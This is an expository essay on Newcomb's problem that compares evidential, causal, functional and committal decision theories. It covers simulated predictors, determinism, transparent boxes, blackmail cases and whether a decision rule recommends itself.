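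There is some evidence that this would work. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice in a small-stakes Newcomb problem. The program didn't exist, but they found afterwards that a simple rule based on earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. As Neal notes, these figures are probably too high, because the psychologists picked the rule using the same 40 people.

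Such a predictor can't foresee out-of-character acts. If someone in the larger group takes one box, she has an 86% chance of finding it empty. Once she knows her group and the predictor's rule, her choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, as with Alf and the judge of character, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

Neal thinks she should take both boxes even if she doesn't know what links her choice to the forecast, because she would take both if she knew exactly what the link was. It might be her upbringing, for example, or the books she has read. Ahmed's answer to a similar argument is that her act is a sign of what is in the box only until she learns what the link is, so an evidential decision theorist can consistently choose differently before and after learning it.

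Neal also describes a version in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills every opaque box if most of the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Suppose the agent knows that the majority is 80% but not which choice it favours. If she considers herself typical, her choice is 80% likely to match the majority's, so EDT recommends one box. Yet every player finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers therefore can't defend their choice by saying that they end up richer, which they can do in the standard problem.

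### A predictor that runs a copy of her

Neal doubts that sorting people could ever make a predictor nearly perfect. Someone's choice might depend on whether she recalls a particular memory, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. He argues that the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts and surroundings in detail to foresee such things. A perfect simulation would make the same mistakes she did, as the stability argument requires. But quantum physics prevents anyone from copying a person's exact physical state without disturbing it, and he suspects that some people's choices depend on details too fine to capture. A computer program would be much easier to predict, because the predictor could get a perfect forecast by running a copy of it on a faster machine with the same inputs.

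Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether something has a mind depends on how it works and not on what it is made of. A detailed simulation of a woman would then be conscious and would think that it was standing in front of the boxes. So the woman can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is the simulation, the predictor hasn't filled the real boxes yet, and her choice determines what it puts in them. The table shows how much the real woman receives:

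| | She is real, the copy takes one | She is real, the copy takes both | She is the copy, the real woman takes one | She is the copy, the real woman takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. Neal gives her an even chance of being real or simulated, and assumes that she wants the real woman to get the money in either case. Then:

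U(one box) − U(both boxes) = ½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,500

For EDT, let R be the probability that the other version of her makes the same choice:

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 999,000 × R

With a perfect simulation, R is 1 and the difference in V is the usual $999,000. The difference in U is half as large because U includes the effect of only one of the two choosers.

CDT now recommends one box too, whatever she expects herself to do, so one-boxing is also the only reflectively stable choice for a causal decision theorist. By the same arithmetic, one-boxing has the higher U if the chance that she is the simulation is greater than 1 in 1,001.

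A two-boxer could reply that the simulation wouldn't care what happens to the real woman. If so, the woman choosing should act as if she were real, and CDT again recommends both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who can never be sure that she isn't the real woman. Another reply is that a simulation could be accurate without being conscious. The woman would then know that she was real, and Neal would favour taking both boxes. A two-boxer could also say that this isn't Newcomb's problem, because the woman is supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty.

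A perfect predictor might not need a simulation. A programmer can read a two-line program that always takes one box and know what it will do without running it. If a similar shortcut existed for people, the predictor could use it without creating a simulated person who might be the agent, and EDT and CDT would disagree as before.

### When it pays to choose at random

Suppose the simulations are less reliable, so the predictor runs three and goes with the majority. Neal supposes that the real woman and her simulations all choose at random, each taking one box with probability p, and that their results are independent. She has a one in four chance of being real. If she is simulated, her choice affects the forecast only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). So:

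U(one box) − U(both boxes) = −¼ × 1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

If they are all certain to take one box, no single simulation can change the majority, and two-boxing is better by $250. The two acts tie when p is about 0.99983, and if she moves slightly away from this point in either direction, she has a reason to move back. At this point, the real woman can expect $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if they all took one box. V gives the same answer, because he assumes that her p is evidence about what the others do but the result of her own random choice isn't.

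The equation also holds if they all take both boxes, since no single simulation can change the majority in that case either. But the real woman then gets only $1,000. She gains nothing by choosing at random, because a perfect predictor also predicts the result.

### A decision she has already made

Spohn was a committed two-boxer for decades before he concluded that causal decision theorists should take one box. He argues that the decision to take a box may come early enough to affect the forecast, even though the act of taking it comes too late. This argument doesn't need a simulation.

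Spohn explains this with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers a woman $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention, and she gets the money whether or not she drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she can't honestly intend to. Spohn replies that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. Her decision causes the scanner's reading, so tonight she should decide to drink, and tomorrow she drinks without reconsidering.

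Spohn suggests that in Newcomb's problem the decision to take one box causes both the forecast and the act, so CDT can take the decision's effect on the forecast into account. Eells also thought that the forecast and the act had a common cause, but on his account it influenced the forecast separately from the agent's decision. Spohn compares his own account to a variant of the smoking example in which the desire to smoke, not a gene, causes cancer. It is then better not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

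One objection is that she may first hear about the boxes when they are already in front of her. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one box all along, just as people can find on reflection that they had already decided. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) also argues that the choice and the forecast share a cause. It compares decisions to golf swings, which are extended processes. Neal objects that people can reconsider a long-held view and reach a quite different conclusion.

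This objection seems right about real people, but it also implies that the predictor isn't perfect. If the predictor bases its forecast on an earlier commitment, it will be wrong about anyone who later changes her mind or slips. To be perfect, it would have to foresee that too.

If the agent's deliberation only reveals an old commitment, she isn't choosing it now, and any choice she does make now comes too late to have caused the forecast. Causal decision theorists already recommended deciding on one box before the predictor examines her.

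### If the past determines her act

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. If it is true, a predictor that knew enough about both could foresee every slip, and the LessWrong commenter wouldn't have to worry about neurons that fire at random after the scan. But determinism doesn't show that any actual predictor knows enough.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, argues that an agent's beliefs about determinism should also affect how she chooses. He starts from an example of Ahmed's. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and you are certain that determinism is true. Let P be the statement that the laws and the state of the universe yesterday guarantee that you keep your arm down. Your payoffs are:

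| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising your arm is $9 better in each column, and you can't affect whether P is true, so CDT recommends raising it. But if you raise it, P is false and you lose $1. If you keep it down, P is true and you win $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep it down, since you know that you can't get the $10.

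His rule is to hold fixed whatever you can't affect, and to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. The rule gives the same answer as EDT if you are certain that those facts determine your act, and the same answer as CDT if you are certain that they don't. Otherwise it gives a weighted average of the two.

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that nothing has determined her act, one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. If she is certain that something has, one-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000. Even if she were certain that the forecast was right, Kment would tell her to take both boxes if she believed that nothing had determined her act in advance.

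Critics may object that the rule's advice changes too abruptly. Suppose she becomes certain that the past gives one of her acts a 99% chance, then a 99.9% chance, and so on. Under the rule, she should take both boxes until the chance reaches 100%, when one-boxing becomes far better. Kment replies that the relevant probabilities change just as abruptly. While the past allows both acts, assuming that one-boxing is compatible with the past gives her no information about what is in the box. Once the past allows only one act, the same assumption implies that she will take one box, so the box is probably full.

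The change is less abrupt if she is unsure whether determinism is true. By his formula, an undecided agent facing a perfect predictor should take one box if she thinks determinism is more than about 0.2% likely. But the result now depends on how sure she is of what she will do. Suppose she thinks determinism is 50% likely, whichever act she performs, and that the forecast will be right either way. If she is more than about 99.93% sure what she will do, then by the formula she should take both boxes, even if she expects to take one. One-boxing comes out ahead at every p between 0 and 1, as it does with EDT, only if she is certain that the past determines her act.

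In cases like Ahmed's, Joyce thinks that if the past determines an agent's act, she isn't really choosing, so she should evaluate her options on the assumption that it doesn't. In Newcomb's problem, this would favour taking both boxes. Kment objects with another case, in which someone highly confident of determinism has to bet for or against it. Betting for it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. Joyce's reasoning seems to imply that she should ignore the possibility of determinism and bet against it to win the $1, which is hard to accept.

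### If the predictor sees the act itself

A predictor that could look into the future wouldn't need to study her character or her brain. It would see what she does, whether a slip or a considered choice, so its forecast would always match. In a passage Craig quotes, Nozick conceded that she should then take only one box. Spohn says nobody has ever disputed one-boxing if her act causes the forecast. CDT takes into account all the things she can influence, which here include the contents of the opaque box. U is therefore 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both, the same as V.

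She needs only a slight suspicion that causation works backwards like this. Let b be her probability that her act causes a matching forecast. One-boxing is $999,000 better if it does and $1,000 worse if it doesn't, so:

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 999,000b − 1,000(1 − b) = 1,000,000b − 1,000

CDT recommends taking one box if b, the agent's credence in backward causation, is greater than 1 in 1,000. Nozick and Neal rule out backward causation by stipulation, so a causal decision theorist facing a perfect predictor must be certain that the forecast matches her act and that her act does nothing to make it match.

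Craig denies that foreknowledge requires backward causation. His predictor is God, who knows every truth, including truths about the future. If the agent will take one box tomorrow, it is already true today that she will, and God knows it because it is true. Craig says that her choice makes this true without causing it to be true. He adds that if God can't possibly be wrong, she can't possibly take both boxes and find the million. He concludes that even someone who holds the past fixed, as Lewis does, should take one box.

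It's hard to see how her act could determine what God puts in the box without something very like causation. But if her act does determine the contents, it matters little whether we call the relation causation, because she would be wrong to assume that the contents would have been the same if she had chosen differently.

### Can anyone understand the problem?

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that Newcomb's problem is impossible to understand, however the predictor works. Their argument goes roughly like this:

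1. If the agent doesn't believe that the contents of the opaque box depend on a prediction, she should obviously take both boxes, and there is no puzzle.
2. So she must believe that the predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take.
3. How many she will take depends on her circumstances, so we have to say what they are.
4. They are circumstances in which she believes that the predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take.
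5. This description again includes "how many boxes she will take", so we have to say in which circumstances, and so on for ever.
6. Nobody can understand an infinitely long description, so nobody can understand Newcomb's problem, let alone solve it.

We could end the regress by replacing "how many boxes she will take" with "that she will take two boxes". But then she would believe the opaque box was empty, so she should take both.

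Maitzen and Wilson think the regress comes back even if EDT needs only the right conditional probabilities, not a predictor. P(full | one box) is defined only if the agent gives one-boxing a nonzero probability. They say that a rational agent will do this only if she already accepts that P(full | one box) is high, and she can accept that only if it is defined.

Their argument shows that the description is circular, but a circular description can still be easy to understand. A shop might have a notice that reads, "A camera is filming everyone who reads this notice." A customer knows which notice it means because she is looking at it, so she doesn't have to keep replacing "this notice" with the text of the notice. Similarly, the agent doesn't need a complete description of her situation to understand that the predictor has forecast what she will do in it.

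A situation that fits the description also has to exist, and Neal explains how a predictor could find one. It tells some people, falsely at first, that it is 80% accurate, and sees what they choose. If it can predict people who believe this with only 70% accuracy, it tells the next group a lower figure, and continues until the figure it announces is the accuracy it can achieve. People's choices then depend on a true belief about the predictor. Neal accepts that the only figure that works might be 50%, but thinks this is unlikely.

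The circularity in the probabilities is no worse. An agent who sometimes fails to do what she thinks is rational will give one-boxing a nonzero probability whether or not she thinks it is rational, so P(full | one box) is defined before she considers whether one-boxing is rational. An agent who never fails in this way can treat conditional probabilities as basic.

Maitzen and Wilson compare Newcomb's problem to the Liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which looks meaningful but arguably isn't. If the Liar is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. A perfect predictor that hides its forecast doesn't create a contradiction like this, because the forecast can match the choice whether someone takes one box or both.

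## Would an evidential decision theorist keep her rule if she could replace it?

An agent can be content with each choice her rule recommends and still wish she had a different rule. Some writers therefore call a rule stable only if an agent who follows it would not, given the chance, replace it or bind herself to act against it. Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision, so we can ask whether an agent who used a given rule to make that decision would choose the same rule.

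*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) turns this into a precise test. A comprehensive strategy gives an act for every decision problem an agent might face. A rule is self-recommending if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest. Meacham leaves out agents who expect to forget things, to want different things later or to break the rule. For example, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar should stay away if he expects to start drinking there. His rule would rank "go and don't drink" higher, but that only shows he can't trust himself to follow the rule.

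### Before the forecast and after it

Suppose Beth hears about the boxes a week before a perfect predictor examines her, and she can bind herself to either choice. Here is what each rule makes of her options then and later, with q as her probability that the opaque box is full:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, before the forecast | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| EDT, at the closed boxes | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
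| CDT, before the forecast | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| CDT, at the closed boxes | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |

Beth has no reason to replace EDT, because it recommends the same choice at both times. If she failed to follow it 1% of the time, she would pay up to $9,990 to prevent those mistakes, but that would help her follow EDT rather than replace it.

A causal decision theorist would pay up to $999,000 to commit herself to taking one box before the predictor made its forecast, but she would pay nothing to do so afterwards. Soares and Fallenstein describe the same reversal in a program that follows CDT and will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the program rewrite itself to cooperate. Afterwards, it recommends leaving the code alone, because neither copy can influence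 the other.

A causal decision theorist would not switch to a rule that always takes one box either. Soares and Fallenstein show that she would choose a rule that takes account of its effect on predictions made after the switch but still ignores earlier ones. In Meacham's example, the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. She can never influence that forecast, so a causal decision theorist will take both boxes even if she can bind herself to taking one. An evidential decision theorist would still treat binding herself as evidence of what the predictor foresaw, so the date of the forecast makes no difference to her.

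Whether EDT's earlier and later advice agree depends on the predictor. Alf, facing the judge of character, can expect $990. If he could turn himself into a Beth before the judge examined him, he could expect $1,000,010. Under EDT, he should do so, even though a convinced Beth should take both boxes. He would therefore have to bind himself against following his own rule, which he wouldn't have to do with a perfect predictor and closed boxes.

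Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable in much the same way as CDT, but they don't work through an example of an evidential agent rewriting itself. Newcomb's problem provides one only when the boxes are open.

### When she can see the million

In the transparent version of the problem, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone after seeing the million in it.

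Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and she sees the million. It is there whatever she does, so V is 1,000,000 for one box and 1,001,000 for both. EDT recommends both boxes, and so does CDT. But a predictor that expects this will leave the box empty, so she will rarely be in a position to take the extra thousand. Before the forecast, the two plans look like this, if she takes both boxes whenever the second is empty:

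| What she will do if she sees the million | Chance of seeing it | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 99% | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | 1% | $11,000 |

Under EDT, she should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,010 beforehand to bind herself to taking one box. This is Meacham's main example of EDT failing to recommend itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the transparent-box problem to Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a woman dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he believes she will pay him $1,000 once they arrive. He can spot a lie 99% of the time. If she follows either EDT or CDT, she will keep her money once she is safe. If she knows this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and he will probably leave her there. Many people think she should pay the driver but should also take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky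 and Soares argue that the two problems are the same, and that we react to them differently because we vividly picture dying in the desert or feel that we owe the driver something.

With a perfect predictor, the agent sees the million only if she will leave the thousand behind. Taking both boxes after seeing it therefore has probability zero, and V(both boxes) is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares define EDT to ignore acts of probability zero. On that definition, she takes one box, the predictor foresees this, and she always finds the million, so she has no reason to bind herself.

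The result is less secure than it was with closed boxes, where the slightest doubt about what she would do made both values defined, and one-boxing was $999,000 ahead. Here, if she doubts what she will do on seeing the million, she also doubts the predictor. If she thinks there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that it has made a mistake, V is defined again, and taking both boxes is $1,000 ahead.

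She could instead assign a value directly to taking both boxes when she can see the million dollars, but she would then have to suppose that either the predictor or her eyes had made a mistake. Most people would doubt the predictor before they doubted that the money was there. If she reasons this way, she will take both boxes. A perfect predictor will have foreseen that, so she will find the second box empty, and beforehand she would have paid up to $999,000 to bind herself to one-boxing. A perfect predictor therefore makes EDT stable here only if she leaves two-boxing out of her comparison or keeps trusting the predictor over her own eyes.

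### Paying not to know

Someone who can't commit to a choice in advance might avoid seeing information that would change it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold, which conflicts with the usual view in economics that a rational person never expects to be worse off for learning something.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a version in which the second box is opaque again, but the experimenters will reveal its contents unless the agent pays them $1. The predictor has forecast whether she will pay and which boxes she will take. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent who pays will take one box and can expect $989,999. An agent who doesn't pay will take both boxes whatever she learns, and can expect $11,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, and would do so at any price below $979,000.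 A causal decision theorist would not pay.

Isaacs and Levinstein criticize EDT, but they don't think this case is a strong objection to it. The agent pays to stop herself from later making a choice she already considers bad. If she could commit to one-boxing for free, she would do that and keep her dollar. An evidentialist can add that the economists' principle assumes that the act of looking into the box is no evidence of what is in it, but in this problem people who look usually find nothing.

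That answer doesn't work as well for an example that Meacham takes from Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox, and the agent has to bet on every game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2. A bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. The Yankees are the better bet, with an expected gain of $0.70 a game, compared with an expected loss of $0.70 for the Red Sox. But before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win it. If she is going to win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. If she follows EDT, she therefore bets on the Red Sox every time, and over ten games she can expect to lose $7 instead of gaining $7.

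She would pay up to $1.40 a game not to hear the prediction, or to commit herself to betting on the Yankees. Although the predictor is perfect, nothing is undefined, because she could win or lose either bet. Isaacs and Levinstein find it odd that the predictions are about whether her bets will succeed and that the argument concerns only the long run. They cite Ahmed and Price for a longer criticism of both points.

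Their own example has no predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. They show him a coloured light in each of two rounds. Each light has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. They erase his memory between rounds, and he knows he will make the same choice each time he sees red.

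If John doesn't pay, a red light makes him 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, he may have rigged the red light himself, so it is weaker evidence of tails. In a version where one light is bright and the other dim, his confidence if he pays is about 87%. EDT therefore recommends paying, although the money doesn't affect the coin or any later choice. Before he sees a light, his chance of torture is 50% whether he plans to pay or not, so EDT would then recommend binding himself not to pay.

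Meacham's test excludes agents who expect to lose their memories, so John's case doesn't strictly count. But Isaacs and Levinstein say the case can be rebuilt without memory loss by giving John a twin who is sure to choose as he does.

Lewis complained that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein report Ahmed's reply that a theory does this only if it recommends manipulating beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. They agree that EDT doesn't recommend the pill. But they think John's payment is just as pointless as taking it, whether or not it counts as managing the news, and it's hard to see what he gets for his dollar.

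### The friend who has looked inside

A two-boxer can argue the same way against one-boxing with closed boxes. The friend who knows what is in the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever it contained. Schwarz states the principle behind this argument in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*: if you prefer A to B given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B without knowing the answer.

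He links the principle to consistency over time. Suppose the agent registers her choice, then learns what is in the box and can change her mind for a small fee. An evidential decision theorist would like to register one box and stay with it. But she can't stick to that plan, because once she knows what is in the box, she will pay the fee and switch to both.

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed argues that the principle is false. In Schwarz's adaptation of his counterexample, you can spend your money on armour for tomorrow's battle or on drink, and you care much more about surviving than about drinking. You should obviously buy the armour. Now suppose a time-traveller tells you whether you will survive. If you are going to die, the armour is a waste of money, and if you are going to live, you don't need it, so you would prefer the drink either way. If this is right, we shouldn't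 always do what a better-informed friend would certainly advise.

Schwarz doesn't accept that you would prefer the drink whichever answer you got. If you learn that you will die and you decide against the armour, you should think it quite likely that you will die from a blow the armour would have stopped, so you can hardly be content with your decision. If you learn that you will live and you expect to wear the armour, you should think that it may well be what saves you, so you could reasonably buy it.

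This answer relies on asking what the armour would have done, which is how a causal decision theorist evaluates acts. Schwarz suspects that people will disagree about the armour just as they do about Newcomb's problem. If so, the example won't persuade anyone to change sides. He also accepts that the principle fails if "prefer" just means "would be gladder to learn". He thinks this shows that the act we would be gladdest to learn of isn't always the one most worth choosing.

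The friend's advice has less force when the predictor is perfect. If he tells the agent that the box is full, she can infer that she will take one box, and if he tells her that it is empty, she can infer that she will take both. Only one option has a defined value under EDT in each case, so it is not clear that she prefers both boxes given each answer. A two-boxer will say that she ought to, but this requires holding the contents fixed while imagining her choosing differently, which she has already declined to do.

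### Blackmail by a perfect predictor

A perfect predictor doesn't make EDT stable in every problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a wealthy program that trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He then sends the program a message only if either there is no scandal and the program will pay him $100 million, or there is a scandal and it won't pay. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

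| | Loss if there is a scandal | Loss if there is no scandal | Expected loss before any message | Loss once the message has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays if asked | $150 million | $100 million | $100.2 million | $100 million |
| Refuses if asked | $150 million | $0 | $0.6 million | $150 million |

Once the message has arrived, paying is a sure sign that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. Before it arrives, EDT would recommend spending up to $99.6 million to make paying impossible. CDT recommends refusing at both times, because the payment doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. Both of the program's acts remain possible after it reads the message, so this instability, unlike the one with the transparent box, doesn't depend on how we evaluate an act of probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares, who tell the story with termites instead of a scandal, add that an evidential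 decision theorist pays even if she knows that she is going to.

Among people who receive the message, those who pay lose less than those who refuse, and an evidentialist can point to this in reply. The same kind of comparison makes one-boxing look good. But people who would refuse hardly ever receive the message, and as a group they lose far less than those who would pay.

### Timeless and functional decision theory

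Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), calls an agent reflectively inconsistent if she wishes she had a different decision algorithm. He argues that both evidential and causal decision theorists would choose to imitate his theory in a large class of problems. In one of his examples against evidential decision theory (EDT), people are randomly given one of two sodas. One causes an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream and pays the drinker a million dollars. The other causes an unconscious craving for vanilla and pays nothing. Anyone who then eats vanilla gets $1,000, whichever soda they drank. Before drinking, EDT recommends committing to vanilla, but afterward it recommends chocolate, because wanting chocolate is a sign of having drunk the million-dollar soda.

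Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function. The agent asks which output would lead to the best result, counting its effects wherever anyone computes the function. A good predictor has in effect computed the same function, so she imagines the forecast changing along with her choice. She doesn't imagine the scandal changing, because whether there is one doesn't depend on the function.

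FDT therefore recommends the same choice as EDT when the boxes are closed, and gives the same figures. The two theories differ on the blackmail and the transparent box. An agent who follows FDT refuses to pay the blackmailer, and she leaves the thousand even when she can see the million. In both cases she does what an evidential decision theorist would have bound herself to do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in all "fair" problems, meaning roughly those where the agent's beliefs are accurate and her payoff depends only on how she behaves in the problem.

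Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. They also have no general method for working out what would be different if a function had a different output, which is as impossible as a sum having a different answer. An evidential decision theorist needs only conditional probabilities, which are much better understood. FDT's proponents have so far argued from examples that it is stable, and have not proved it.

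### Does a rule have to recommend itself?

The obvious defence of EDT is to blame its trouble on the agent's inability to bind herself. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory this way. In their example, Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, each smaller than the last. She is better off accepting each slice, whatever she does about the others, but God will expel her from Eden if she accepts infinitely many. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number. They concluded that her inability to do so isn't a fault in her reasoning.

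Meacham shows that if we consider only agents who can bind themselves, as this defence does, both EDT and CDT recommend themselves after all. An evidential decision theorist would commit herself to one box before looking, and Eve would limit herself to a finite number of slices. The defence would also help EDT more than CDT in the argument about who ends up rich, because binding solves the evidential decision theorist's problem with the transparent box but comes too late for a causal decision theorist whose choice was predicted before she was born.

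Meacham rejects the defence that the rule does well when the agent can bind herself. Being able to bind herself gives her more options, which makes it a different problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly in the original. Omniscience would be useful too, he notes, but that doesn't excuse a rule that recommends bad choices to people who aren't omniscient. The defence would be reasonable if no rule could do better without binding, but he thinks some can.

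Meacham's candidate is committal decision theory, under which an agent should do whatever she would have bound herself to do, judging by her initial probabilities and desires. What she learns later still matters, because the strategy she would have chosen specifies different acts for different evidence. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar idea, in which an agent chooses a policy for all the observations she might make and then applies it to the one she does make. An agent who follows the evidential version of Meacham's rule takes one box whether the boxes are closed or transparent.

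Meacham concedes that such rules also have strange results. His would send the alcoholic to the bar, even though he will probably drink there, because going and staying sober was the best plan. It would also have someone walk away from $1,000 that she can see, when the million is already hers. Some decision theorists accept instead that a rational person can want to bind herself. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Joyce and Simon Burgess take this view of CDT, and an evidential decision theorist could say the same about EDT in the transparent-box and blackmail cases. With closed boxes and a perfect predictor, she doesn't have to, because her rule already recommends the choice she would have bound herself to.
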